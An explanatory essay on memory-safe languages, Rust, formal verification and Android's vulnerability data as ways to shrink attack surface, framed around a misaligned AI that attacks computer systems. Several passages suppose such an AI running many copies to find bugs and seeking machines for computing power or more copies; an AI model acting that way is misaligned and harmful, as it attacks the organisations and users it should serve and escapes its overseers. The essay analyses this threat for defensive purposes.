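# Reducing attack surface by design: memory-safe code and verified components as a defence against misaligned AI

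## What is an attack surface, and why does its size burden defenders?

The attack surface of a computer system is the set of points where an outsider can send it input or otherwise affect it. Most organisations defend those points by monitoring and patching. They search records of system activity for signs of intrusion so that they can respond, and they install corrected software when someone finds a flaw. Another approach changes the software so that whole kinds of flaw can no longer occur. It relies on memory-safe programming languages, which confine a program to the memory it is allowed to use, and on formal verification, which uses a machine-checked mathematical proof to show that a program meets a precise statement of what it must do.

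Misaligned AI is a new problem for this older field. A misaligned AI pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, here by attacking computer systems. It could run many copies of itself at once. Defenders would then face a coverage burden, the work of guarding every system through which any copy might enter. Rebuilt software might lighten this burden sooner than more monitoring and faster patching could, but that depends on costs and rates, and comparing the approaches requires a few exact terms.

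### The basic terms

The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a *vulnerability* as a weakness in a system, its procedures, its controls or its implementation that a threat source could exploit. For example, if a web shop shows customers their invoices at numbered addresses and never checks who is asking, anyone who changes the number can see another customer's invoice. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of software flaws, defines the term more broadly. Its *Vulnerability* page includes any conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a security policy, whether the cause is a software defect, a configuration choice, an unexpected interaction between systems or a change in their surroundings. Better programming languages can address only some of these causes.

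An exploit is an input, program or procedure that uses a vulnerability to produce an actual effect. For the web shop, a short script that counts up through the invoice numbers and saves each page would be an exploit.

A vulnerability class is a family of flaws with one cause. The idea rests on the concept of a weakness. NIST's entry for *weakness*, using wording from MITRE's public catalogue of flaw types, describes it as a condition that could contribute to the introduction of vulnerabilities. Writing past the end of a buffer, a fixed-length stretch of memory, is one class, and it occurs in font renderers, video decoders and network drivers. The web shop's missing permission check belongs to another class, which memory safety does not prevent.

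The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a security claim to hold, including hardware and tools. NIST's entry for *trusted computing base (TCB)* is slightly narrower, covering all the protection mechanisms in hardware, firmware and software that together enforce a security policy. For example, the claim that one app on a phone cannot read another app's messages depends on the processor, the firmware that starts the phone, the kernel (the core program that controls the hardware and keeps apps apart) and the compiler that translated the kernel's source code into machine instructions. A calculator app is outside the trusted computing base because the claim holds even if that app is full of bugs.

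### Measuring an attack surface

NIST defines a system's *attack surface* as the points on its boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. A home router's attack surface includes its settings page, Wi-Fi radio, remote maintenance port and update mechanism. The literature review *attack surface definitions* found that researchers and practitioners use the phrase in different senses. Some mean a list of open connections and running services, while others include all the code that an unauthenticated user can reach.

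Manadhata and Wing (2011), in *An Attack Surface Metric*, turned the idea into a measurement. An analyst first lists three kinds of resource: the entry and exit points (the program's functions that receive data from outside or send data out), the channels through which outsiders connect, such as network sockets, and the untrusted data items, such as files that both the program and its users can write. Each resource then gets a ratio of the damage it would allow to the effort an attacker must spend to use it. For a function, the privilege with which it runs stands in for damage, and the access rights a caller needs stand in for effort. The measurement is the sum of the ratios for each kind of resource:

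attack surface = (Σ damage/effort over entry and exit points, Σ damage/effort over channels, Σ damage/effort over data items)

With made-up scores, a function that runs with administrator rights (damage 5) and that anyone on the internet can call (effort 1) contributes 5. A function with ordinary rights (damage 2) that only a logged-in administrator can call (effort 5) contributes 0.4. The scores are the analyst's judgement, so an earlier technical report, *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata, Tan and colleagues, 2007), included a sensitivity analysis of the parameters.

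*A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) notes that the metric does not depend on whether any of the listed points has a flaw behind it, and warns that uninstalling a security product shrinks the measured surface but may leave the system no safer. Conversely, a mail server rewritten in a memory-safe language, with the same functions, connections and privileges, would score the same as before, although far fewer of its entry points might lead to anything an attacker can use. "Reducing attack surface" can therefore mean either removing entry points or reducing the flaws behind those that remain. Safe languages and proofs mostly do the latter.

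### One entrance against all of them

Attackers are usually said to have the advantage because a defender must protect every entrance, while an attacker needs only one. Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) quantifies this argument. Suppose a product as large as Windows 2000 has a million bugs, and a tester needs a billion hours on average to find any particular bug. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one bug a year. The defender has the source code, a large expert staff and 10 million hours of testing a year. Anderson wrote that this defender would find 100,000 bugs a year, with a 10% chance that the attacker's bug was among them, but his inputs give 10,000 bugs and a 1% chance. Even with 10,000 times the attacker's testing hours, the defender would probably miss the attacker's bug, because different testers find different bugs.

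Anderson considered possible ways to overcome the attacker's advantage. If only 1% of the bugs matter for security, the attacker needs a hundred helpers, but that is still much cheaper than effective defence. A single fix might remove many critical bugs together. If half of them are stack overflows, a common form of writing past the end of a buffer, a new compiler could perhaps eliminate them all. Or designers could make the security-critical part of the system, its trusted computing base, so small that testers can find every bug in it. Memory-safe languages are an example of the single fix, and verified kernels are an example of the small critical part. Anderson doubted that a minimal trusted computing base would arrive soon, because it makes applications harder to write and platform vendors compete for application developers.

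Anderson's model also gives a rough estimate of what many copies of an AI system could find. With 10,000 security-critical bugs, human attackers need about 100,000 hours to find each one. A thousand copies running continuously would work 8.76 million hours a year, nearly as much as his national defender. If each copy were as productive per hour as a human tester, and the copies did not duplicate each other's searches, they would find about 88 critical bugs in a year, of which the defender would know roughly one. Removing whole classes of bugs that made up half the total would still leave the attacker with about 44 a year, while removing 99% would leave fewer than one.

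Defenders can run copies too. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) summarise a result of Garfinkel and Dafoe on how the contest changes as both sides invest more. At low levels of investment, extra effort tends to help the attacker, because the defender has probably not found the flaw the attacker finds. At high levels it helps the defender, because a system that doesn't change has a finite number of flaws and a defender who invests enough can find them all. In Anderson's model, the defender would need about 4.6 billion hours to find 99% of the bugs, or roughly half a million copies running for a year. Murphy and Stone caution that real systems keep changing, because vendors add functions and alter the underlying code, and security fixes introduce new flaws.

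Murphy and Stone argue that although targets were plentiful, a shortage of skilled attackers has so far held down the number of attacks, because most steps, from choosing a victim to moving through an unfamiliar network, needed human judgement. AI agents remove much of that limit. According to *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026), they can probe thousands of targets continuously and adaptively at almost no additional cost. Murphy and Stone also say the threat of prosecution helps restrain human attackers, but it is hard to see how it would restrain a misaligned AI.

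*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) provides evidence that attackers do not automatically have the advantage. It tested AI agents in capture-the-flag contests, in which each side protects its own machines while trying to break into its opponent's. Defending agents patched successfully in 54.3% of cases and attacking agents gained initial access in 28.3%, but the defenders' lead vanished once the researchers imposed operational constraints. Rounds lasted fifteen minutes, which may understate what a patient attacker could do, and the researchers could not always tell whether an agent had missed a flaw or failed to exploit it. The results are weak evidence about how thousands of unequal organisations would fare under attack for months.

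Alex Gaynor, in *The worst truism in information security*, rejects the premise that defenders must be perfect. He holds that they succeed when breaking in costs more than the assets are worth. A sandbox, an enclosure that limits what a program can reach, may force the attacker to find and combine several flaws. Monitoring shifts the burden to the intruder, who, once inside, has to avoid every mistake that would raise an alarm. Gaynor is right about this, and any fair comparison has to give monitoring credit for it. But his cost test fits a misaligned AI less well than it fits a thief. An AI system that wants computing power or a place to run more copies might find some use for almost any machine, and cheap labour lowers the cost of breaking in.

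### A simple model of breaches

Writers measure the "offence-defence balance" in quite different ways. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) mentions the extent of damage, the difficulty of an operation and its efficiency. It also doubts that establishing which side is ahead is very useful, since the aim either way is to move the balance towards defence. The number of intrusions that nobody stops in time is a narrower measure and easier to reason about.

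Let N be the number of systems that an attacker targets in one campaign. Let p be the chance that the campaign can exploit any given system, and d the chance that monitoring stops an intrusion before it does its harm. Each system then suffers an undetected breach with probability p(1−d). Adding these up over all the systems gives

expected undetected breaches = N·p·(1−d).

A single system escapes with probability 1−p(1−d). If the systems are independent, all N escape with that probability raised to the power N, so

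chance of at least one undetected breach = 1−(1−p(1−d))^N.

If an attacker targets 10,000 systems with a 1% chance of exploiting each, and monitoring stops nine in ten intrusions, the attacker exploits about 100 systems and monitoring stops about 90 of those intrusions. About ten get through, so at least one undetected breach is practically certain. If the chance of exploiting each system were a hundred times smaller, at 0.01%, and monitoring stayed the same, the expected number of undetected breaches would fall to 0.1, and the chance of having any would fall to about 10%.

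| Chance of exploiting each system (p) | Intrusions that monitoring stops (d) | Expected undetected breaches among 10,000 systems | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 10 | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 1 | 63% |
| 1% | 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 0.01% | 90% | 0.1 | about 10% |
| 1% | 99.9% | 0.1 | about 10% |

A tenfold cut in p has the same effect as a tenfold cut in missed intrusions, because only the product of p and 1−d enters the formula. *Defense in Depth* (2019), a mathematical treatment of layered defences, describes the same kind of trade-off. It plots the combinations of number and hardness of defences that give equal overall protection. In one of its examples, with a fixed budget, a modest number of medium-hard defences did best. The model of breaches gives no reason in principle to prefer either safer code or better monitoring. In practice, the choice depends on how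 soon defenders can get each tenfold improvement, on how many machines and at what price.

### Where the assumptions fail

Systems are not independent, because many run the same code. Suppose all 10,000 systems run one program, and the chance of the attacker finding a usable flaw in it is 0.01%. The expected number of undetected breaches is still 0.1. But the chance of any breach is only about 0.01%, and if one happens, all 10,000 systems are exposed at once and about 1,000 intrusions get past the monitoring. Anderson described the same concentration from the attacker's side, using the example of a US intelligence agency that discovers a flaw in Windows 2000. The agency can report the flaw and protect 250 million Americans, or keep quiet and operate against 400 million Europeans and 100 million Japanese. Shared code also makes repair easier, since one corrected component can protect everyone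 who installs it.

Monitoring has a similar problem, because the model treats the detection rate d as a fixed property of the defender when it depends on who is attacking. Gaynor warns that a defender who overestimates detection, or underestimates the attacker's resources, may reason carefully and still conclude that a weak system is secure. A detection rate of 90% measured against ordinary criminals might be far too high an estimate for an AI attacker, which *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) expects to do in minutes what took people weeks.

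Repetition also affects the two terms differently. An attacker who has searched a program thoroughly and found nothing gains little by searching the same code again with the same skill. But each new intrusion is another chance to evade monitoring. If a flaw stays open and monitoring stops nine attempts in ten, ten separate attempts give the attacker a 65% chance of getting through at least once. This figure applies to organisations that do not fix the flaw after the first alarm, as an alert defender would.

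There are many of those, and a capable attacker will look for them. In the model, the campaign is spread evenly over systems with the same p, but an attacker who needs only one foothold starts where p(1−d) is highest. Suppose a defender has the 10,000 well-protected systems, with 0.1 expected breaches in total, plus one forgotten server that nobody monitors and that the attacker has an even chance of exploiting. That server adds 0.5 expected breaches, five times as many as all the others together. Murphy and Stone call firms in this position "trailing-edge organizations": they depend on old software, have few security staff and have so far been safe largely because attacking them was not worth a skilled person's time. According to government figures they cite, only 40% of UK businesses had adopted two-factor authentication and only 32% had a policy of applying security updates within two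 weeks.

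## How does a memory error give an attacker control, and how does a safe language prevent it?

The old software that these organisations depend on includes a lot of C and C++. In both languages the programmer has to decide how much memory each piece of data gets, keep the program within that memory, and free it when the program no longer needs it. *SoK: Eternal War in Memory* (Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, 2013) is the classic account of attacks on such programs. In its account, an attack starts when a mistake makes a pointer, a variable that holds a memory address, invalid. The program then reads or writes through the pointer, and what the attacker gains depends on what lies at that address.

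### Writing past the end of a buffer

This C function copies a name into a user's account record:

```c
struct account { char name[8]; bool is_admin; };

void set_name(struct account *a, const char *input) {
    strcpy(a->name, input);
}
```

The record has room for eight characters, and the `is_admin` flag occupies the next byte. The library function `strcpy` copies characters until it reaches the input's terminating zero byte, and the code never checks whether the input fits. If an outsider sends a nine-letter name, the ninth letter overwrites `is_admin`. In practice any value other than zero counts as true, so the program treats that user as an administrator. *SoK: Sanitizing for Security* (2018), a survey of tools that detect such errors, uses a similar record as its example. Szekeres and colleagues call this a data-only attack, because the program still runs the instructions its developers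 wrote, but on data the attacker has altered.

A buffer can also lie close to information that directs the program itself. When one function calls another, the program saves a return address, the place in the code where it should resume afterwards. On common processors this address goes on the stack, the region of memory that also holds the called function's local variables:

```c
void greet(const char *input) {
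    char name[8];
    strcpy(name, input);
    printf("Hello, %s\n", name);
}
```

A long enough input fills `name`, continues into the memory beyond it and overwrites the return address. When `greet` finishes, the processor jumps to the address from the input. *CleanStack* (2025), a proposed defence for the stack, calls this a contiguous attack because it corrupts everything between the buffer and the target. If the attacker instead controls an array index that the program never checks, a single write can hit the target and leave the data in between untouched.

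The attacker still has to supply a useful address. In the classic attacks, the input carried machine instructions and the new return address pointed to them. Later attacks chain together fragments of code that the program already contains. To find those fragments, an attacker can use a memory error to read the program's memory. According to Szekeres and colleagues, a common way is to overwrite the recorded length of a text string, so that when the program outputs the string, it also outputs the memory that follows.

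### Using memory after giving it back

Programs also request memory while they run, from a region called the heap, and return it when they no longer need it. The next example shows a program that closes a user's session too early:

```c
struct session { void (*on_close)(void); char user[24]; };

struct session *s = malloc(sizeof *s);   // request memory
s->on_close = log_out;                   // store a function's address
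free(s);                                 // give the memory back

char *msg = malloc(sizeof *s);           // may receive the same memory
read_message(msg, sizeof *s);            // fill it with network data
s->on_close();                           // use the old pointer
```

After `free`, the variable `s` still holds the old address, which makes it a dangling pointer. The memory manager may give the same memory to the incoming message, and often will, because the sizes match. The first bytes of the message then sit where the program expects the address of `log_out`. The last line jumps to the address those bytes represent, which the sender of the message chose.

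This error is called a use-after-free. Exploiting it takes more luck or preparation than exploiting an overflow, because a new object must usually have reused the memory first. A double free, in which the program returns the same memory twice, is a special case. The memory manager may then treat the attacker's data as its own bookkeeping records and write to an address the attacker chose.

The account record and the greeting both violate *spatial* safety, because the program accesses memory outside an object's bounds. The session violates *temporal* safety, because the program uses an object whose lifetime has ended. *Non-control-Data Attacks and Defenses* (2025), a review of data-only attacks, concludes that a program with complete spatial and temporal safety would resist every memory-corruption attack, including those that don't change a return address. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026),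 a thesis on memory protection in processors, adds a third kind, *initialisation* safety, which forbids reading memory before the program has stored anything in it. *PACSan* (2022), which describes another protection, instead excludes uninitialised variables from memory safety. These variables matter to an attacker under either definition, since their memory may still contain a previous user's password.

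### Bounds checks and garbage collection

Java and Go prevent the overflow with a check at run time. Each array carries its length, and the program compares every index with that length before it reads or writes. An out-of-range index produces an error instead of a stray write.

They prevent the use-after-free by not letting the programmer call `free`. Instead, a garbage collector runs alongside the program and reclaims the memory of objects that the program can no longer reach through any pointer. In the session example, the object would stay in place as long as `s` pointed to it, and the last line would call `log_out` as intended. *Off to the Races* (Cox, 2010) lists the rules that make this work in Go: indices must be in bounds, and a program cannot reinterpret the bits of one type as another, invent a pointer, or release memory itself.

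Cox also names two ways around those rules. Go's `unsafe` package bypasses them openly, and a data race can bypass them by accident. In a data race, two threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) access the same memory without coordination, and at least one of them writes. Ralf Jung's *There is no memory safety without thread safety* (2025) demonstrates the problem with a short program. Go stores certain values as a pair of pointers, one to the data and one to the functions that handle it. One thread keeps replacing such a pair, which takes two separate writes. Another thread sometimes reads between the writes and gets the data of one type with the functions of another. The program then treats the integer 42 as a memory address and crashes. Jung points out that someone could extend the trick to corrupt memory at will.

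Java allows data races too, but its designers made sure that a thread can at worst see an outdated value, never an invalid pointer. Jung therefore argues that the useful property is the absence of *undefined behaviour*, where the language's definition sets no limit on what the program may do. Go is not quite memory-safe by that standard. He concedes that Go is much closer to a safe language than to C, and that attackers may find data races less useful than overflows. For a defender choosing what to rewrite, the gap between C and Go matters far more than the gap between Go and Java.

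### Ownership and borrowing in Rust

Garbage collection takes some control over memory away from the programmer, and people who write operating systems and device drivers often need that control. Szekeres and colleagues called it unrealistic to rewrite vulnerable programs in safe languages, partly for this reason and partly because billions of lines of C and C++ already exist. Rust, which came into wide use later, gives programmers control over memory without garbage collection, but the existing code would still have to be rewritten.

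In Rust every value has one owner, usually a variable. The compiler inserts instructions that release the value's memory when the owner goes out of scope, so the program needs neither a garbage collector nor a call to `free`. Passing a value to another function or thread can move ownership, and the compiler then rejects any further use of the old variable.

Moving everything would be tedious, so a program can also *borrow* a value through a reference. Rust's *References and Borrowing*, a chapter of the language's official textbook, gives two rules. At any moment a value may have either one reference that can change it or any number of read-only references, but not both. And a reference must always be valid. The compiler refuses to translate this program:

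```rust
fn main() {
    let mut scores = vec![10, 20, 30];
    let last = &scores[2];    // read-only reference into the list
    scores.push(40);          // error: this line changes the list
    println!("{last}");       // the reference is still in use here
}
```

The error message is "cannot borrow `scores` as mutable because it is also borrowed as immutable". The program breaks the rule against having a read-only reference and one that allows changes at the same time, because `push` has to change the list while `last` still refers to it. Brown University's *References and Borrowing*, an edition of the same textbook with extra explanations, uses an almost identical program to show why the rule matters. The list has room for only three numbers, so to add a fourth, `push` must request a larger block of memory, copy the numbers into it and release the old block. `last` would then point to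 released memory, and the final line would be a use-after-free.

To detect this, the compiler works out each reference's *lifetime*, the part of the program where the reference is still in use. Here the lifetime extends from the third line to the fifth, which includes the `push`. If the programmer swaps the last two statements, the lifetime ends before the list changes and the program compiles. The rule is deliberately stricter than necessary. If the list had spare room, `push` would leave the old numbers in place and the rejected program would run correctly, but the compiler does not rely on that.

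The same rule prevents data races, because two threads cannot both access a value if one of them has permission to change it. The compiler makes these checks before the program runs, so they add no run-time overhead. Array indices often depend on input, so Rust checks them at run time, as Java and Go do.

| Language | Access outside an object | Use of released memory | Data races |
|---|---|---|---|
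| C and C++ | Programmer must avoid it | Programmer must avoid it | Programmer must avoid them |
| Java | Run-time check | Garbage collector | Possible, but cannot corrupt memory |
| Go | Run-time check | Garbage collector | Possible, and can corrupt memory |
| Safe Rust | Run-time check | Compile-time rules | Compile-time rules |

### Unsafe Rust and the interface around it

Some correct programs cannot follow these rules. An operating system has to write to fixed addresses that control a disk or a network card, and no compiler can confirm that the address is right or that the device will respond as its manual describes. Tsinghua University's *Unsafe Rust*, a copy of another chapter of the textbook, explains that Rust has a second, unsafe mode partly because hardware is itself unsafe and Rust's designers wanted people to be able to write operating systems in the language.

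A programmer enters this mode by marking a block of code `unsafe`. Rust's handbook on the subject lists five additional things that the block may do:

- follow a raw pointer, whose validity the compiler does not track
- call functions marked as unsafe, including all C functions
- declare that a type meets a safety requirement that the compiler cannot check, for example that threads may share it
- read or change global variables that other code can also change
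- read the fields of a union, a type that stores different kinds of data in the same place.

The other rules still apply inside the block. For these five operations, the programmer answers for memory safety just as in C.

Libraries are meant to contain the risk by wrapping unsafe code in functions that any safe program can call. Such an interface is *sound* if no purely safe program can cause undefined behaviour through it, whatever arguments it passes and whatever order it calls the functions in. For example, the standard-library code behind the list in the example above handles raw memory in unsafe blocks, but the programmer who calls `push` never sees them. If the wrapper is sound, reviewers looking for memory errors can check the library and skip the thousands of programs that use it.

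### What RustBelt proved

*RustBelt* (Jung, Jourdan and colleagues, 2018) gave the first machine-checked proof that this arrangement can work. Proofs that a language is safe usually assume that all code obeys a fixed set of rules, but any Rust programmer can publish a library whose internals break the rules. *RustBelt* therefore defines each type independently of the compiler's checks, by a logical statement of which memory a value of that type gives access to and on what terms. Unsafe code counts as having a type if it behaves as the statement requires, even though the compiler cannot confirm this.

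Jung and colleagues then proved that all code that passes the type checker satisfies these statements, and that a program that satisfies them never reaches undefined behaviour. Each library that contains unsafe code still needs its own proof that it meets one condition. If every such library in a program meets its condition, the whole program never reaches undefined behaviour. They proved the conditions for versions of about ten library components, including locks and shared pointers.

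One of these, `Cell`, lets a program change a value through a shared reference, which the borrowing rules otherwise forbid. This is safe partly because a program can only copy values into and out of a cell and can never obtain a pointer to its contents, so a change cannot leave a pointer dangling. `Cell` is also not declared shareable between threads, so the compiler rejects any program in which two threads use the same cell.

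The proof covers a small language that the researchers designed to capture Rust's central features. It leaves out traits, Rust's way of declaring what a type can do, and simplifies how processors order memory accesses by different threads. The researchers translated the libraries into this language before verifying them, so an error in the real library code or in the compiler could still break the guarantee. While studying the model, they found an unknown soundness bug in Rust itself. RustBelt is good evidence that Rust's design is right, but it does not cover the thousands of libraries that nobody has proved anything about.

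### How well the wrappers hold

Many of those libraries have faults. *UnsafeChecker* (2026), an automatic analysis tool, found 114 previously unknown bugs in 83 crates (Rust packages). Momeu and Sen (2026), in *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings*, had AI agents audit 16 widely used crates that wrap C and C++ libraries. The agents read the Rust code alongside the C or C++ code it wraps, looked for rules that the wrapper failed to enforce, and wrote programs that broke them. They found 225 cases of undefined behaviour, and 11 more in the wrappers for Rust code in the Linux kernel.

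One of the paper's examples is `ssh2`, a crate that wraps a C library for secure remote login. A program with no unsafe blocks asks which login methods a server accepts and receives a reference to some text. When the program asks again, the C library frees that text. The wrapper's types do not record this, so the compiler still allows the program to read the freed text through the old reference, which is a use-after-free.

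Not all of the 225 cases give an attacker a way into a real system. A function counts as unsound even if no existing program calls it in the harmful way, and the total includes violations of Rust's reference rules that do not corrupt memory with today's compilers. Even so, the median audit cost less than $50, and a misaligned AI could run the same search, though defenders can run it first. Momeu and Sen had reported 83 of their findings, including some that did not involve undefined behaviour, and maintainers had fixed 26 of them.

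Operating system developers have had trouble confining unsafe code to a few places. *Asterinas* (2025), which presents a new kernel in Rust, found unsafe code in 55% of the crates in the Rust parts of Linux, 93% in Tock, 62% in RedLeaf and 32% in Theseus. These figures exaggerate how much code needs special care, because a crate with one unsafe line counts the same as a crate full of them, but they show how widely unsafe code is scattered. In *Asterinas*, only a small core may use unsafe Rust, and all other services must use safe Rust. This core is the software part of the trusted computing base for memory safety. *Tock* (2026), its developers' account of a kernel that now runs on ten million computers, reports that banning unsafe code from certain crates worked well. Where they permitted it, contributors kept finding new ways to use it, and the developers wish they had built more wrappers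 early on.

### Flaws that safe code can still contain

*Asterinas* repeats an estimate that memory errors account for 60 to 70% of the vulnerabilities in system software written in C. Rust's safety guarantee is deliberately narrow, and according to the Rust handbook, the language considers even deleting the production database "safe".

Logic errors are the broadest gap in a safe language's protection. In *Add "Logic errors" as behavior not considered unsafe* (2021), a change to Rust's reference manual, Ojeda wrote that code with a logic error may give incorrect results or stop, but will not cause undefined behaviour. The web shop with the missing permission check would expose the same data if it were written in Rust, because the compiler has no information about who should see which invoice.

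Safe code can also contain timing errors. Rust's *Data Races and Race Conditions* explains that safe code excludes data races but not race conditions in general. Suppose a bank's program checks a balance, releases its lock on the account, and then takes the lock again to deduct the money. Two withdrawals sent together could both pass the check before either reduces the balance. This could overdraw the account without a data race, because the program holds the lock during each memory access.

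Injection attacks exploit a different language from the one the program is written in. This line of Rust builds a command for a database:

```rust
let query = format!("SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE customer = '{name}'");
```

A program might look up invoices by inserting a customer's name into a database command. If an outsider puts a quotation mark in the name, the database may treat the rest of the name as part of the command and return other customers' invoices. The Rust compiler treats the resulting command as ordinary text. Developers can prevent this attack by sending the command and the name to the database separately, but memory safety does not require them to.

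A safe language cannot protect against a leaked password either. An intruder who logs in with one uses the program as its designers intended, and only a second login factor or monitoring is likely to hinder them.

Safe Rust does not prevent all arithmetic errors. Rust's *Behavior not considered unsafe* classes integer overflow, where a result is too large for the space reserved for it, as a programmer's error outside the safety guarantee. In C, an overflow while calculating a buffer's size can lead directly to a write past the buffer's end. In safe Rust, the calculated size may still be wrong, but the bounds check stops the write.

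When that check fails, the affected thread normally stops, and often the whole program does too. An attacker who could have taken over a C server can then only crash the Rust version. If the same input crashes it every time, though, they can keep the service offline until someone fixes the code.

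## What happened where memory-safe code replaced C and C++?

Around 2019 the developers of Android, Google's operating system for phones, began moving new development to memory-safe languages. They used Java and Kotlin where they could, and Rust for low-level parts that would otherwise have needed C or C++. They left most of the existing C and C++ code in place. In 2019 memory errors caused 76% of Android's vulnerabilities. By 2024 the share was 24% (Google, 2024), and *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) put it below 20% for 2025.

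The number of memory errors also fell, so their share did not shrink only because other kinds of flaw became more common. The Hacker News (2025), a security news site, reports 223 in 2019 and fewer than 50 in 2024. Google projected 36 for 2024, based on the 27 published by September. If the percentages and the counts cover the same flaws, Android's other vulnerabilities rose from about 70 in 2019 to about 115 in 2024, while the total roughly halved. The security gain is probably larger than the halving suggests, because Google found that memory errors tend to be more severe than other flaws, easier to reach remotely and more likely to be exploited in real attacks.

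### Why it was enough to change the new code

Google's explanation is that old flaws gradually disappear as people find and fix them. Suppose that in any year testers are equally likely to find any hidden flaw, whatever its age. The time a flaw survives then follows an exponential distribution. If λ is the average lifetime, the share of flaws still hidden after t years is

share remaining = e^(−t/λ).

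In a hypothetical project, developers introduce 100 memory errors a year, and each stays hidden for an average of 2.5 years. The number of hidden errors settles at 250, because at that point testers find 100 a year, as many as the developers add. If all new code is memory-safe from then on, the number falls to about 34 after five years, even if nobody rewrites old code. If the developers only halve the number of new errors, about 140 remain after the same period.

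Google simulated a more realistic case, with numbers similar to those of its own projects. The code doubled in size every six years, flaws lasted 2.5 years on average, and the switch to safe languages for new code took ten years. Memory errors dropped steeply by the end, even though the project then contained more unsafe code than at the start, because most of that code was old and testers had already found many of its flaws. Google therefore advises organisations to spend money on making Rust and C++ work together easily, so that developers can add safe code to an old program without replacing the rest.

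Decay alone does not seem to explain all of Android's improvement. With a 2.5-year lifetime, a complete stop to new memory errors in 2019 would have cut the yearly count from 223 to about 30 by 2024. The actual count fell to 36 without such a stop. According to Vander Stoep, Google's own Android developers added far more C++ than Rust until 2022, and about equal amounts in 2024. Google acknowledges that the results were better than its simulation and suggests that parallel work on the safety of existing C and C++ code may have helped. Nobody can say how much each measure contributed, because there is no version of Android still written entirely in C++ for comparison.

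### How long flaws survive

The decay argument depends on the average lifetime of a vulnerability. Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) measured this for 11 open-source C and C++ projects in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* They estimated when developers had introduced each of 5,914 known vulnerabilities, using its fix and the project's change history. They checked the method against 1,171 flaws whose origin others had already traced by hand.

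The average lifetime was about 1,500 days, though the projects differed widely. An exponential curve fitted well for all but the oldest 2% of flaws. The last two columns of the table apply the formula above to the measured averages, assuming that developers add no new flaws.

| Code | Average lifetime | Flaws left after five years | Time to remove 90% of flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium (browser) | 2.1 years | 9% | 5 years |
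| Google's simulation | 2.5 years | 14% | 6 years |
| All flaws in the study | 4.1 years | 30% | 9 years |
| Linux kernel | 4.7 years | 35% | 11 years |
| OpenSSL (encryption library) | 7.1 years | 50% | 16 years |

Google's case is thus a favourable one. A project like OpenSSL would need about 16 years to get a tenfold reduction from new code alone. Defenders who want it sooner have to deal with the old code too.

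Alexopoulos and colleagues also found direct evidence that flaws are concentrated in newer code. The flaws developers fixed were younger on average than the code as a whole, which would not happen if old and new code were equally faulty. Within a project, memory errors stayed in the code about as long as other flaws, so it is reasonable to apply the general decay rate to them. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, studied 22 years of flaws in the operating system OpenBSD and nine years of flaws in the browser Firefox. Both became less vulnerable with time, although today's developers did not necessarily write more secure code than earlier ones.

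Time alone doesn't make a project safe if developers keep adding flaws. Across the 11 projects, the average age of the flaws fixed in a given year rose by about 43 days per year. Alexopoulos and colleagues think it more likely that developers were introducing flaws at least as fast as they fixed them than that the projects were running out of new flaws and clearing the backlog. If the backlog had been clearing, the distribution of flaw ages should have changed shape, but it stayed exponential.

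The study could only include flaws that somebody had found. If old code also contains flaws that the usual methods rarely uncover, the true average lifetime is longer than 1,500 days and old code is less safe than the formula implies.

### Is Rust code a thousand times safer?

Vander Stoep reported that Android contained about five million lines of Rust in 2025 and that its developers had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in them. It was a buffer overflow in unsafe Rust in CrabbyAVIF, a library that decodes images, and they fixed it before any public release. They still gave it a public identifier, CVE-2025-48530, so that manufacturers would treat the fix as urgent. (A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.)

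Even if the flaw had been released, Android's default hardened memory allocator, Scudo, would have made it harmless on many phones. Scudo surrounds large blocks of memory with pages no program may touch, so the overflow crashed the program before it could corrupt anything. The crash helped developers find the flaw, but the crash report did not show that an overflow was the cause, which slowed them down. Not every manufacturer uses Scudo, and Google is trying to make it mandatory.

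One flaw in five million lines is 0.2 per million. Vander Stoep compared this with about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ code and claimed a reduction of more than 1,000 times. The raw ratio is 5,000. One flaw is too few to estimate a rate precisely, but chance alone does not undermine the claim. If flaws occur independently, the 95% interval for the true average is 0.03 to 5.6 flaws per five million lines. The upper end is 1.1 per million, about 900 times fewer than in C and C++.

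Differences between the two bodies of code are a bigger problem. The Rust code is young, so testers have had less time to find its flaws. If the average line is two years old, the lifetimes above imply that testers have found between 40% and 55% of the flaws they will eventually find, and correcting for this would reduce the ratio by a factor of two or three. The C and C++ code has also had many more years of attention from researchers and automated tools. Developers may have chosen Rust for different kinds of component, perhaps with cleaner designs. The count of one also soon looked out of date, because in December 2025, a month after Vander Stoep's post, Linux developers disclosed a memory error in a Rust component of the kernel, with a crash log from an Android 16 build. Vander Stoep does not specify whether the five million lines include the kernel.

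However, the difference would disappear only if a great many flaws had been missed. If Android's Rust code contained ten memory-safety vulnerabilities instead of one, the ratio would be 500, and if it contained 50, the ratio would be 100. A hundredfold advantage therefore looks fairly safe, but the thousandfold figure needs confirmation from people who search the Rust code as hard as others have searched the C++.

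About 4% of Android's Rust code, or roughly 200,000 lines, is in unsafe blocks. If those lines were as faulty as C and C++ code, they would contain about 200 memory errors. Developers have found far fewer, which Vander Stoep attributes to the checks that still apply inside the blocks, the wrappers around them and the extra care that reviewers take.

### The effect on development speed

Safer code would spread slowly if it took much longer to write, but at Google it seems to take less time. Vander Stoep compared Rust and C++ changes of similar size by Google's Android developers, many of whom work in both languages. The Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions and spent about 25% less time in review. Developers also withdrew medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often after accepting them. This difference matters most because a withdrawn change causes repeated reviews and can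 hold up other teams.

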